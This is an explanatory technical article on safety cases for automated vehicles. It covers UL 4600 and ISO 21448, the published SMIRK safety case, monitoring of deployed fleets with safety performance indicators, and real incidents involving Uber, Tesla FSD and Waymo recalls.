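A safety case under UL 4600 consists of claims, arguments and evidence. Presenting the standard to the US mining industry, Fratrik and Nneji (2020) put these as three questions: "What does safe mean?", "Why do we think it's safe?" and "Where's the data?" For the low-sun car, one claim might be that it slows for pedestrians often enough. The argument would explain why 200 staged approaches and a year of driving support that claim, and the evidence would be the records of both.

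Most of the 291-page third edition lists matters that developers might overlook, which UL calls "prompt elements". According to Mobility Engineering, each clause states a requirement, followed by prompts graded as mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended. The prompts range from lightning striking a moving car to black tyre treads lying on fresh black asphalt. Developers can skip prompts that don't apply to their vehicle, but UL (2023) treats the lists as incomplete and expects developers to extend them.

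UL 4600 mostly does not prescribe how the work is done. It requires a few specific documents, such as a hazard log, but the first edition, *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (UL, 2020), accepts any reasonable way of finding the hazards to log.

UL also states that the standard sets no performance criteria and no acceptable level of risk. Under the standard's definitions, a vehicle is safe if its remaining risk is acceptable, and the safety case determines what is acceptable. Koopman and Widen acknowledge that this gives the writers of the case latitude. A developer could choose a limit of 10⁻⁵ serious injuries per hour, a hundred times the limit in the running example, and write a complete case for it. An assessor could challenge the reasons for that limit but could not show that it exceeds any limit in UL 4600.

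Koopman described the assessment process in 2021, when the first edition was current, in *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*. Experts on the development team examine the technical substance of the safety case. An independent assessor then mainly audits whether the case is complete and whether each claim can be traced to its evidence. The assessor may be an employee of the developer, although Koopman encourages companies to hire an outside firm. The developer receives no certificate and does not have to publish the case or announce that it conforms.

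An outsider therefore learns little from being told only that a car conforms to UL 4600. The useful follow-up questions are what risk limit the developer chose, who assessed the safety case and whether anyone outside the company has read it.

### Where its terms differ from ISO 21448

Koopman and Widen describe UL 4600's terminology as intended to be compatible with ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. However, the published scope of the third edition uses neither "functional insufficiency" nor "triggering condition", and neither term is among the core definitions they quote. UL 4600 does use "operational design domain" and covers reasonably foreseeable misuse.

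| Subject | ISO 21448 | UL 4600 |
|---|---|---|
| What can go wrong | Harm, meaning injury to people | Loss, which also includes damage to property, animals and the environment |
| What is good enough | Absence of unreasonable risk | Acceptable risk, as the safety case defines it |
| What the analysis covers | The intended functionality of the vehicle | The "item": the vehicle plus any infrastructure, services and support that affect its safety |
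| The low-sun miss | A performance insufficiency that a triggering condition activates | Possible effects of misleading sensor data or incomplete training data |

The last row is a translation, since UL 4600 does not discuss this example. A developer who already has a SOTIF analysis can use it in the safety case, because UL 4600's scope expressly includes how conformance with ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 contributes to safety. But the analysis will leave gaps. For example, a robotaxi that stops safely but blocks a fire engine has injured nobody directly, so its developers may never have treated that stop as hazardous behaviour.

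### What it asks about learned perception

UL 4600 covers the effects of inaccurate, incomplete or biased data, and names training data, test data and field reports separately. For the low-sun car, a shortage of low-sun images in the training data makes the detector worse, and testing won't reveal the weakness if the test data has the same shortage. If the developers drew both sets from the same summer recordings, the detector could score well and still miss the old man in January. The standard also covers the effects of inaccurate simulation models, so a developer who tests glare in a simulator has to argue that the simulated glare is realistic enough.

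A developer who excludes a difficult condition from the ODD still has to argue in the safety case that the exclusion creates no unacceptable risk. UL gives the example of a vehicle whose ODD excludes snow. Snow may still fall without a forecast, so the developer argues that the vehicle can end its trip by stopping in its lane, and that snow is rare enough locally for the extra risk of such stops to be acceptable.

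The developers of the low-sun car in the running example could not use that argument. The car faces a low sun for 0.25% of its driving time, so 100 cars each driving ten hours a day would spend a total of about 2.5 hours a day stopped in traffic. The developers would do better to argue that the route planner keeps the cars off westbound streets at that hour, and to show what happens when roadworks force a car onto one.

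UL 4600 covers rare objects and events even when nobody could list them all. UL's examples include a field with cows and hay bales that serves as an overflow car park, and a crowd that has spilled into the street at a fire. The developer has to consider such situations and argue that the risk is acceptable, but the vehicle does not have to provide full service in them. The argument could be, for example, that the car recognises the scene as unfamiliar and stops.

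That argument depends on recognition, which is difficult for a brittle detector, meaning one whose output can change greatly when its input changes slightly. Koopman and Widen give the example of training data with too few people wearing yellow. The network might then fail to recognise a construction worker in yellow as someone directing traffic, or even as a person, and nothing in particular would cause it to report that anything was unusual.

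UL 4600 covers the vehicle's whole life, including updates and changes in the kinds of objects on the road. Each retraining is therefore a safety matter, and the work it requires depends on how the developers built the case. *The missing link* (2021) proposes a structure for perception components in which the claims follow from the task, such as detecting pedestrians, rather than the particular network. After retraining, the developers recheck the lowest-level bounds on misperception against the same test sets and recompute the higher-level bounds from those. This saves a lot of work, but if a team retrains 26 times a year and releases a version only when it passes the same test set, it will gradually select networks that suit those images. To prevent this, the team needs to replace some of the test images regularly or keep a second set that the developers never see.

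### One branch of a case

Suppose the top claim is that missed pedestrians lead to no more than 10⁻⁷ serious injuries per hour in this ODD, and that this risk is acceptable. The table shows one way to support this claim. A defeater is a finding that would give an assessor good reason to reject a step in the argument.

| Step | Support | Number or judgement | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The limit of 10⁻⁷ is acceptable | Comparison with competent human drivers | Judgement about a number | The human figures come from more dangerous roads |
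| 2. One failure to slow in 200 seriously injures someone | Crash data, simulation | Number, if the data fit this car | This car hits people at higher speeds than human drivers do |
| 3. Listed conditions cause at most 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ failures per hour | Staged trials, recorded traffic | Number | The trials reused a few mannequins |
| 4. Unlisted conditions cause at most 5 × 10⁻⁶ failures per hour | 600,000 hours without such a failure | Number, if routes and software are representative | One unlisted failure, or a retrained detector |
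| 5. No group of pedestrians bears an unreasonable risk | Separate trials for each group | Judgement about the groups, then numbers | A high miss rate in a group nobody tested |
| 6. The car responds safely on leaving its ODD | Tests of sudden rain, diversions and blocked lenses | Mostly judgement | The car drives on without noticing |

The failure rates in steps 3 and 4 add up to 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, and a two-hundredth of that is 10⁻⁷, which leaves no margin. If the developers had 95% confidence in each of the two rates, they could claim only 90% confidence in the sum, before allowing for any doubt about step 2.

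The numbers also depend on judgements without a stated margin of error. An assessor can quickly recalculate the 8.3% upper bound for unusual outlines in step 3, but someone has to look at the mannequins to judge whether they resembled real people with mattresses.

A defeater does not always invalidate the safety case. If an assessor finds that the human benchmark in step 1 includes drunk drivers, the developers can recalculate it and check whether the car still meets the stricter limit. But if a test car fails to slow for a man in an inflatable costume, step 4 has failed, and adding costumes to the list of known conditions does not make the hours already driven valid evidence again.

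### SMIRK, a complete published case

Companies seldom publish a full safety case, which makes the one in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) unusually useful. SMIRK is an open-source emergency braking system that uses radar to find objects ahead and a neural network to decide from the camera image whether an object is a pedestrian. It runs only in a simulator, and the researchers stress that nobody should ever put it in a real vehicle.

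SMIRK is a driver-assistance system, so it falls outside UL 4600. Its developers followed the SOTIF process and AMLAS, a six-stage method from the University of York for assuring machine learning. AMLAS calls for 34 documents and datasets and supplies patterns for the argument, which is drawn as a diagram of linked claims and evidence. SMIRK's safety case has the claim–argument–evidence structure that UL 4600 requires, but it covers only the learned component.

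SMIRK's ODD is deliberately small, limited to a rural road in clear daylight with the sun overhead, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one upright pedestrian. The hazard analysis identified two dangers. Missing a pedestrian could easily be fatal, but the driver can still brake. Braking when no pedestrian is there can also be fatal, and the driver can do nothing to counteract it.

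To reduce ghost braking, the researchers added an out-of-distribution monitor, which rejects images unlike the training data. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. If the reconstruction is poor, the monitor treats the image as unfamiliar and SMIRK does not brake.

Engineers who had not developed the network tested it on 208,884 simulated images it had not been trained on. These are the results for the four main performance requirements.

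| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The network meets the limit on false positives only with the monitor, but the monitor makes close-range misses about 18 times as frequent. Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements, but it does not meet the last one as they wrote it. That one requires 99% of sequences to have no more than one miss, whereas the test report applies a looser limit, under which 3% can have more. The observed rate was 2.3%, so SMIRK passes only under the looser limit.

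SMIRK's performance also differs greatly between pedestrians, which the averages don't show. The 208,884 images include only three human figures: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. Switching on the monitor increased the number of images in which SMIRK missed the woman from 74 to 87, but for the worker the number rose from 54 to 2,600. All the added misses occurred within 50 metres. Each figure appears in the same 616 scenarios, so about a third of the close-range images should show the worker. On that estimate, SMIRK misses him in roughly 8% of the close-range images of him, which is above the 7% limit and casts doubt on whether it meets a separate requirement to identify pedestrians whatever their appearance. The monitor probably treats the worker as unfamiliar because the training images contained two men and a woman in ordinary clothes but no workers.

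This matters more than it would in a system that evaluates each image separately. Once SMIRK's monitor rejects an object, it rejects that object in every later image, so wrongly rejecting a pedestrian once can stop the car from braking for that person at all.

The researchers also ran the complete system through 25 pedestrian scenarios, chosen from 2,430 possible combinations so that every pair of factor levels was covered. SMIRK began braking at the first opportunity in all 25, four of which involved the worker. It still hit the pedestrian twice, once when a person 20 metres away was running towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second. A second set of 25 runs with slightly altered values also succeeded. The 50 runs are not a random sample of encounters. Even if they were, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that SMIRK fails to brake in fewer than about 6% of encounters.

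The safety case also does not connect its limits to a rate of injury. The 93% figure comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance, and the researchers checked it in a feasibility study and later in system tests. A 7% miss rate could mean scattered single misses, or one pedestrian in 14 whom the system never detects. Only the limit on five-image sequences addresses this difference, and it is the one limit that changed between the requirement and the test.

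Borg and colleagues acknowledge that simulated data particularly limit the value of the negative examples, the objects that SMIRK should ignore. They used spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders. The monitor rejected every such shape in the tests, but a statue or a scarecrow would be harder to reject.

Later work fills some of these gaps. Hawkins's 2025 stop-sign example, published by BSI, the British standards body, follows ISO/PAS 8800 from refining safety requirements to building the assurance argument, though it does not address every requirement of that document. BMW's framework for Level 3 driving begins with a limit on severe injuries per hour, which SMIRK lacks. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) proposes a life cycle in which requirements shape the argument during development. SMIRK is still the better exercise for someone learning to assess a safety case,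 because anyone can inspect its data, code and mistakes.

### Whether a low enough risk is the same as safety

Koopman and Widen want to change what a safety case has to prove. They ask readers to imagine automated cars that halve total road deaths but double pedestrian deaths. If 100 people died before, including 20 pedestrians, 50 would die now, including 40 pedestrians. This would be a great success by total deaths, but many people would not accept it.

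They propose defining acceptable safety as meeting a set of constraints. These would normally include a limit on total risk, and others could limit the risk to particular groups or forbid certain behaviour. For example, a car would break the law by rolling through stop signs whenever it detected no one, even if a study found that it had fewer rear-end collisions. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics*, add legal and ethical complications such as negligence and the transfer of risk from one group to another. Koopman (2025), in *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, compares the absence of unreasonable risk with food that is merely non-toxic, which most people would not choose over something edible.

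One objection is that a constraint expressed only in words cannot be compared with a risk limit. For example, two assessors could disagree about whether one miss in 500 encounters satisfies "The car must not neglect wheelchair users." Putze and colleagues make the same point about residual risk.

Another objection is that a qualitative argument invites confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, raised this problem with safety cases in general in 2011. In an example from aviation, a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The official inquiry found that the people responsible for its safety case had widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway".

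Both objections are sound, but they apply more to vague arguments than to Koopman and Widen's proposal. Most of their constraints can be expressed as numbers. A limit on pedestrian deaths is as measurable as a limit on all deaths, though testing it takes more driving because pedestrian deaths are rarer. A ban on rolling stops needs no probability, since a single deliberate one violates it. UL 4600 "highly recommends" adding up the risks of the whole item, so a safety case without any numbers would leave one of the standard's stronger prompts unmet.

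Numerical requirements don't prevent confirmation bias either. SMIRK's performance requirements are all numerical, yet the 1% limit had become 3% by the time of the test. The best protection is to fix the limits before seeing the results and to give someone the job of proving the safety case wrong.

### Checking a case

An assessor with a few days could begin with these checks.

1. Compare the wording of each requirement with the pass criterion in the test report. Any difference needs a dated explanation.
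2. Confirm that the evidence comes from the release under assessment. If it comes from an older one, look for the argument that the difference is harmless.
3. Recalculate the main figures. SMIRK's 3.2% miss rate divides the misses by all close-range images, including those without a pedestrian. Dividing by the images that show one gives 3.4%, a small change here but a large one in a dataset of mostly empty roads.
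4. Break the averages down by type of pedestrian, distance and lighting, and count how many different people the test images show.
5. Read the prompts that the developers marked as not applicable, and the reasons they gave.
6. Ask the author of each argument what finding would change their mind. If they can't name one, the step probably rests on belief.

A common defect is to give evidence that an analysis was done instead of evidence of what it found. "We carried out an STPA" shows only that the analysis took place, but the assessor needs the resulting scenarios and how the developers dealt with each. Developers also use evidence for one claim to support another that it barely bears on. Conformance with ISO 26262 is good evidence for a claim about faults in the camera's electronics, but almost no evidence about whether the network detects people in glare.

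A missing hazard is the hardest defect to find, because every claim in the case may still be true. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that struck a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. The robotaxi braked hard and stopped, then lost track of the pedestrian and pulled over, dragging the person underneath. A case that argued only that the car brakes for pedestrians would not have covered pulling over after a collision. The branch sketched above has the same gap, since all its numbers concern failures to slow.

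### What authorities require

UL 4600, ISO 21448 and ISO/TS 5083 are voluntary unless a regulator or a contract makes them binding. ISO/TS 5083 is the technical specification on designing and validating automated driving systems, and *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* lists it as a 2025 publication. A developer can use any of the three to organise the evidence, but approval depends on the law of each market.

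UN Regulation 157 covers Level 3 lane keeping on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists. It combines an audit of the manufacturer's safety analysis with specific tests. In one test, a car driving at up to 60 km/h must avoid an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses in front of it at up to 5 km/h. UL 4600 avoids setting pass marks like this one. They are easy to enforce, but a car that passes on a cloudy test track could still fail to detect a pedestrian against a low sun, so the audit has to cover conditions that the tests leave out.

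The newer UN rules, Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, apply to automated driving more generally. They require manufacturers to provide a safety case, a safety management system and monitoring after release. Countries that apply the UN regulation use it to approve vehicles before sale, while a global technical regulation takes effect only when a country adopts it into national law.

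China's mandatory national standard on driving automation dates from August 2026. Chinese law forbids companies to make, sell or import products that do not meet a mandatory standard, so a manufacturer cannot substitute a UL 4600 safety case for compliance.

The United States has relied more on action after losses occur. Koopman and Widen explain that NHTSA enforces federal vehicle standards, which mainly cover conventional safety features, and orders recalls when it can link a pattern of losses to a defect. It has not traditionally assessed whether a vehicle reduces total risk compared with human drivers. A manufacturer could therefore have strong statistics for its whole fleet and still face a recall because its cars repeatedly fail to detect people in one situation.

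## Monitoring deployed vehicles for new insufficiencies

Once the low-sun car carries passengers, it will encounter more streets, winters and kinds of coat than its test fleet did, and some of the figures in its safety case will prove wrong. Clause 13 of ISO 21448 covers this operation phase, which begins when customers can use the function.

Clause 13 has one part on topics to observe and another on evaluating and resolving issues. For the low-sun car, the developers might watch for failures to slow, triggering conditions missing from their list, new kinds of misuse, and changes in traffic, such as the arrival of electric scooters. A newly found condition goes through the same loop as one found before release, except that the developers may have to restrict a service that is already running.

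UL 4600 ties this work to the safety case through safety performance indicators (SPIs). An SPI is a measurement with a threshold that shows whether a claim in the case still holds. Fratrik and Nneji list three questions that SPIs should be used to answer. The table applies them to the running example.

| Question | Indicator for the low-sun car | Value in the safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Does the system behave safely? | Failures to slow for a pedestrian | At most 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour |
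| Are the assumptions true? | Encounters with pedestrians in low sun | 2 × 10⁻³ per hour |
| Do the field data look as expected? | Pedestrians confirmed late | 1 in 1,000 encounters |

The second indicator can undermine a claim in the safety case before any car has failed. If the fleet meets pedestrians in low sun three times as often as the developers estimated, the expected rate of failures from listed conditions rises from 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which exceeds the claimed maximum of 1.5 × 10⁻⁵.

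### Working out a threshold for late detections

The car needs a confirmed track by the time it is 20 metres from a pedestrian. Suppose the developers count a detection as late if the track comes at less than 30 metres, so that the count includes many harmless cases. They expect one late detection in 1,000 encounters. At 0.8 encounters per hour, that is 8 × 10⁻⁴ late detections per hour. The estimated rate of failures to slow is 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, so about one late detection in 67 ends in a failure. The developers have to notice if late detections double, because if that share stayed the same, failures would rise to 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is above the limit for the whole car.

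The developers expect ten late detections in 10,000 encounters, which a fleet of 100 cars driving ten hours a day has in 12.5 days. If late detections follow a Poisson distribution, an alert at 16 or more would go off by chance in about 5% of such periods and would catch a doubling of the rate 84% of the time. To raise the chance of catching a doubling to 93% with the same rate of false alarms, the developers need 14,000 encounters and an alert at 21 or more. If they counted the times a car failed to slow instead, they would need more than two years of driving to expect ten.

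The developers repeat the check about 29 times a year, so false alarms accumulate. Setting the alert at 21 for every 10,000 encounters would reduce them from more than one a year to about one in 20 years. But it would catch a doubling in only 44% of periods, so the fleet might drive for weeks before anyone noticed.

An alert means that one claim is no longer supported, though it doesn't prove that the cars are dangerous. The developers should restrict the service or justify continuing it while they look for the cause. Fratrik and Nneji suggest looking in testing, operations, procedures and training data. The pattern of the late detections often helps. If they all come from one car, its lens may be dirty or its camera faulty. If they began across the fleet on the day of a software release, the release is the most likely cause. If they occur on westbound streets in the late afternoon, the cause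 is probably the sun.

A fleet-wide average can hide such a pattern. Only 25 of the 10,000 encounters happen in low sun. If the share of late detections among those rose from 4% to 20%, the expected total of late detections across the fleet would rise from 10 to 14, and the alert at 16 would go off in only a third of periods. Low sun needs its own indicator, but the fleet would take 125 days to collect 250 low-sun encounters, the number in which the developers expect ten late detections.

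The count also leaves out anyone the car never detects, so the indicator would improve if a retrained network completely missed some people whom the old one had detected late. To find missed people, the developers can have reviewers check a sample of recordings. They can also process the recordings with a larger network that has access to images from after the encounter.

### How a car can notice its own misses

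A car can sometimes detect a functional insufficiency while driving and respond at once. ISO's definition of a fallback includes such responses, and one of its examples is a sensor blocked by ice.

The most direct sign of a perception error is disagreement between sensors. If the radar detects an object where the camera network detects only empty road, one of them is wrong. The car can slow down as a precaution and save the recording for the developers. But if it braked hard every time, false radar echoes would cause many needless stops.

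Disagreements between the camera and radar can be used to estimate roughly how many people both sensors missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations from two separate catches in a similar way. Suppose the car passes 10,000 people in dark clothing, the camera misses 1% and the radar 5%, and the misses are independent. Then both sensors detect 9,405 people, only the radar detects 95, and only the camera detects 495. Multiplying 95 by 495 and dividing by 9,405 gives 5, the number of people both sensors missed.

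The method fails when the sensors share a weakness. If the radar misses 20% of the people whom the camera misses, both miss 20 people. The log shows 9,420 people detected by both, 80 only by the radar and 480 only by the camera, and the same calculation gives about 4 hidden misses instead of 20. The number of hidden misses has quadrupled, yet the log contains fewer disagreements than before. The same can happen if developers train camera and lidar networks on labels from annotators who skipped people behind parked cars. Only information from outside the car's perception system can reveal such a miss, for example a collision, a complaint or a person reviewing the recording.

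Gaps in tracking can reveal missed detections using data from only one sensor. A pedestrian in open view cannot vanish for half a second and reappear a metre further on, so a gap like this in the pedestrian's track is good evidence that the system missed them. The evidence often comes too late to help that pedestrian, and the method does not reveal people the system never tracked.

A car can also use an out-of-distribution score, as SMIRK's monitor does. Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2022), in *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks*, argue that the SOTIF process should lead to a requirement for such a monitor, which they call a supervisor. They trained four networks on small photographs of everyday objects and compared three supervisors. The simplest flags an image as unfamiliar if the network's highest class probability is low.

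Supervisors set to catch 95% of the photographs from another collection also rejected between 46% and 72% of the normal test images. For one network, all three supervisors tended to rate random noise as more normal than real photographs. The images were only 32 pixels wide and the networks are now old, so these percentages do not apply to a car. But a car that processes 20 images a second and wrongly rejects even 1% of them has 12 false alarms a minute.

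In low sun, such a score is more likely to flag the glare than the old man, because his faint outline hardly changes the image. This can still be useful, since a car that recognises glare can slow down whether or not it detects anyone. But if the training data include plenty of glare and few people in glare, the image may resemble the data too closely for the score to flag it.

### The death in Tempe

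On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself at night in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crossing. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, published its findings in 2019 in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

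The car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the class changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was moving into the car's path. It detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact, but then delayed braking for one second because Uber had programmed it to do so to avoid reacting to false alarms.

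Under ISO 21448, the triggering condition was a person pushing a bicycle across the road between crossings. The unstable classification was a performance insufficiency. Uber's design also had an insufficiency of specification because it made no provision for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The discarded positions and the delay were design decisions that the software carried out as intended, not coding bugs.

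The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the safety operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by a phone. It also criticised Uber's risk assessment and supervision of its operators. These findings do not conflict with the SOTIF classification, because the operator was the last chance to control a hazard that the car's insufficiencies had created.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changed, and removed the delay. The problem came to light only after a death, but an indicator that counted class changes per tracked object might have exposed it during earlier test drives.

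### Tesla's software in glare, fog and dust

The investigation of Tesla's FSD that followed the crash in Rimrock concerns whether the car can detect its own insufficiencies. FSD relies only on cameras. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it introduced software to detect when the cameras' view had degraded. In the crashes NHTSA has reviewed, this software either did not detect common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. In the additional crashes NHTSA found in Tesla's responses, FSD had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

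The triggering conditions are glare, fog and dust, and the record suggests two performance insufficiencies, one in detecting objects and one in detecting poor visibility. If both functions depend on the same cameras, glare can make both fail at once. There may also be an insufficiency of specification, if Tesla never required the software to recognise some of these conditions. In its July 2026 letter, NHTSA asks Tesla which conditions the system cannot recognise, and how long it takes to recognise the others and alert the driver. The answers could help settle how to classify the failures. NHTSA has not published evidence that rules out hardware or software faults.

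NHTSA is investigating nine crashes, one of them fatal. The count is probably incomplete, because Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying such crashes uniformly. NHTSA has also asked for the monthly mileage in each driving mode, which is needed to calculate a crash rate.

Tesla reported the fatal crash of November 2023 to NHTSA seven months later, and began developing an update to the degradation software the day after the report. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. Tesla has also said that a method it calls direct photon counting eliminates the effect of glare, but in March 2026 NHTSA did not know when Tesla had deployed it or in which cars.

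NHTSA's engineering analysis of Tesla's FSD is still open and has not led to a recall. *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* (Chakraborty, 2026) reports that the analysis covers 3.2 million vehicles and is required before NHTSA can seek a recall.

### Waymo's recalls from 2024 to 2026

Waymo's recalls concern driverless cars, and most are for software that the company had already replaced. The standard form that manufacturers use to describe a defect to NHTSA has a field for the cause. In the five Waymo reports from February 2024, June 2024, May 2025, May 2026 and July 2026, that field is blank or marked "not reported". The categories in this table are therefore inferences from Waymo's descriptions.

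| Recall | Triggering condition | Likely category | How it came to light | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Pickup towed backwards at an angle | Performance insufficiency in predicting motion | Two collisions | Software |
| June 2024 | Pole inside the drivable area | Performance insufficiency, perhaps with a map fault | One collision | Software and map |
| May 2025 | Chains and gates across the road | Insufficiency in detection or response | Waymo's own review, then NHTSA's inquiry | Software |
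| December 2025 | School bus with flashing lights or stop arm out | Unsettled; possibly a bug from an update | Press report and a school district | Software |
| May 2026 | Flooded lane on a faster road | Mainly an insufficiency of specification | One car drove on slowly | Operating limits, with a final remedy to follow |
| July 2026 | Freeway construction zones | Specification and performance | 13 entries in April and May | Operating limits, then software |
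| November 2026 | Closed freeway lanes | Unsettled | Cars entered closed lanes | Remedy in development |
| November 2026 | Police directing traffic by hand | Unsettled | Cars did not stay stopped | Software, by one account |

None of the known remedies replaced hardware, so a random hardware fault is unlikely. It is harder to tell an insufficient specification from insufficient performance. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty car on a 40 mph road that detected flood water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. The car detected the water, so the main problem was probably the rule for what to do next. But the same rule might have been adequate if the car had estimated the depth more accurately.

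The pole recall shows that a failure can require several conditions at once. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), a collision required a pole within the road but no hard road edge on the map, a low "damage score" from the perception system, a planned path through the pole, and no other object nearby that the car would avoid. Pairwise tests could easily have missed this combination. Waymo changed the map to meet the company's own specifications near poles. If the old map did not meet them, a systematic fault in the map combined with an insufficiency in the damage score.

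Waymo attributes the collisions with chains and gates to how the car detected the object "or" how it responded, so it is unclear whether perception was at fault. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) lists 16 such collisions between December 2022 and December 2024, none with injuries. Waymo had already identified the weakness and was working on it when NHTSA began its inquiry, so the scenario was in Area 2 while the cars were still hitting gates.

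Cars that run the same software also fail together. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) describes two such collisions in Phoenix in December 2023. A Waymo car touched a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards at an angle. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Waymo considered the configuration exceptionally rare, but the two collisions were not independent events, which the Poisson formula assumes.

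The incidents at freeway closures also came in clusters. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), one car drove past ramp closure signs into a construction zone in Phoenix on 11 April 2026, and five more did so on 19 April. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing these events on 20 April and restricted freeway driving until the company had made operational changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. The committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving again. Waymo attributes the behaviour to failing to recognise the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The first is a performance insufficiency, and the second looks like a gap in the specified priorities.

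Waymo began installing new software on 16 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June. The update improved the recognition of construction zones, changed the priorities and slowed the cars when they might be in one. The problem continued, and in November California barred the cars from its freeways. The state's motor vehicle department said that three had entered construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions and that another had tried to pass a police car holding back traffic, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

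Days later, Waymo issued the two November recalls. It said that the closed-lane problem had caused no reported collisions or injuries and that it was still developing a remedy. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives the number of vehicles as 4,488, while The Machine Record cites a report of 3,871, the same number as in July. It is unclear from the public record whether the cars again failed to recognise the closures or recognised them and drove on.

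### Foreseeable conditions and incomplete fixes

Most of these conditions were foreseeable. People cross roads away from crossings, the sun shines into cameras, roads flood and crews close lanes at night. Only the pickup towed at an angle was unusual. But recalls are a biased sample, because a common condition produces repeated incidents that a regulator can link to a defect, while a condition that a fleet meets once may never lead to a recall. These recalls are therefore weak evidence that developers should worry less about a heavy tail of rare surprises.

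The school bus case shows how much monitoring can depend on outsiders. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo describes cars that stopped or were stopping for a bus, then drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. If the software treated driving on as correct, an indicator based on the software's own judgement would not have flagged it. NHTSA opened its investigation after a press report of an incident in Atlanta. The school district in Austin, Texas, then reported 19 violations, five of which happened after Waymo had written to reassure it about software updates, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*.

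An update may have introduced this defect. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* reports that the recall covers software released on or after 20 August 2025 and before 5 November. Incidents continued after the 5 November release. The NTSB is investigating two from January 2026 and has not yet determined a probable cause.

Every software fix also changes the system whose risk the developers had estimated, so they have to repeat the earlier tests and restart the count for each indicator. Restricting the service, as Waymo did on flood-prone roads, does not change the software, so earlier driving remains good evidence of how the software behaves in the conditions still allowed.

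Developers also need evidence that a software fix works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that cars had wrongly entered one freeway closure in 500. To show with 95% confidence that an update had lowered this rate at all, the fleet would have to pass about 1,500 closures without entering one. To show that the rate had fallen to a tenth of its earlier value, the fleet would have to pass about 15,000. A hundred cars passing the same row of cones in one night would count as little more than one closure.
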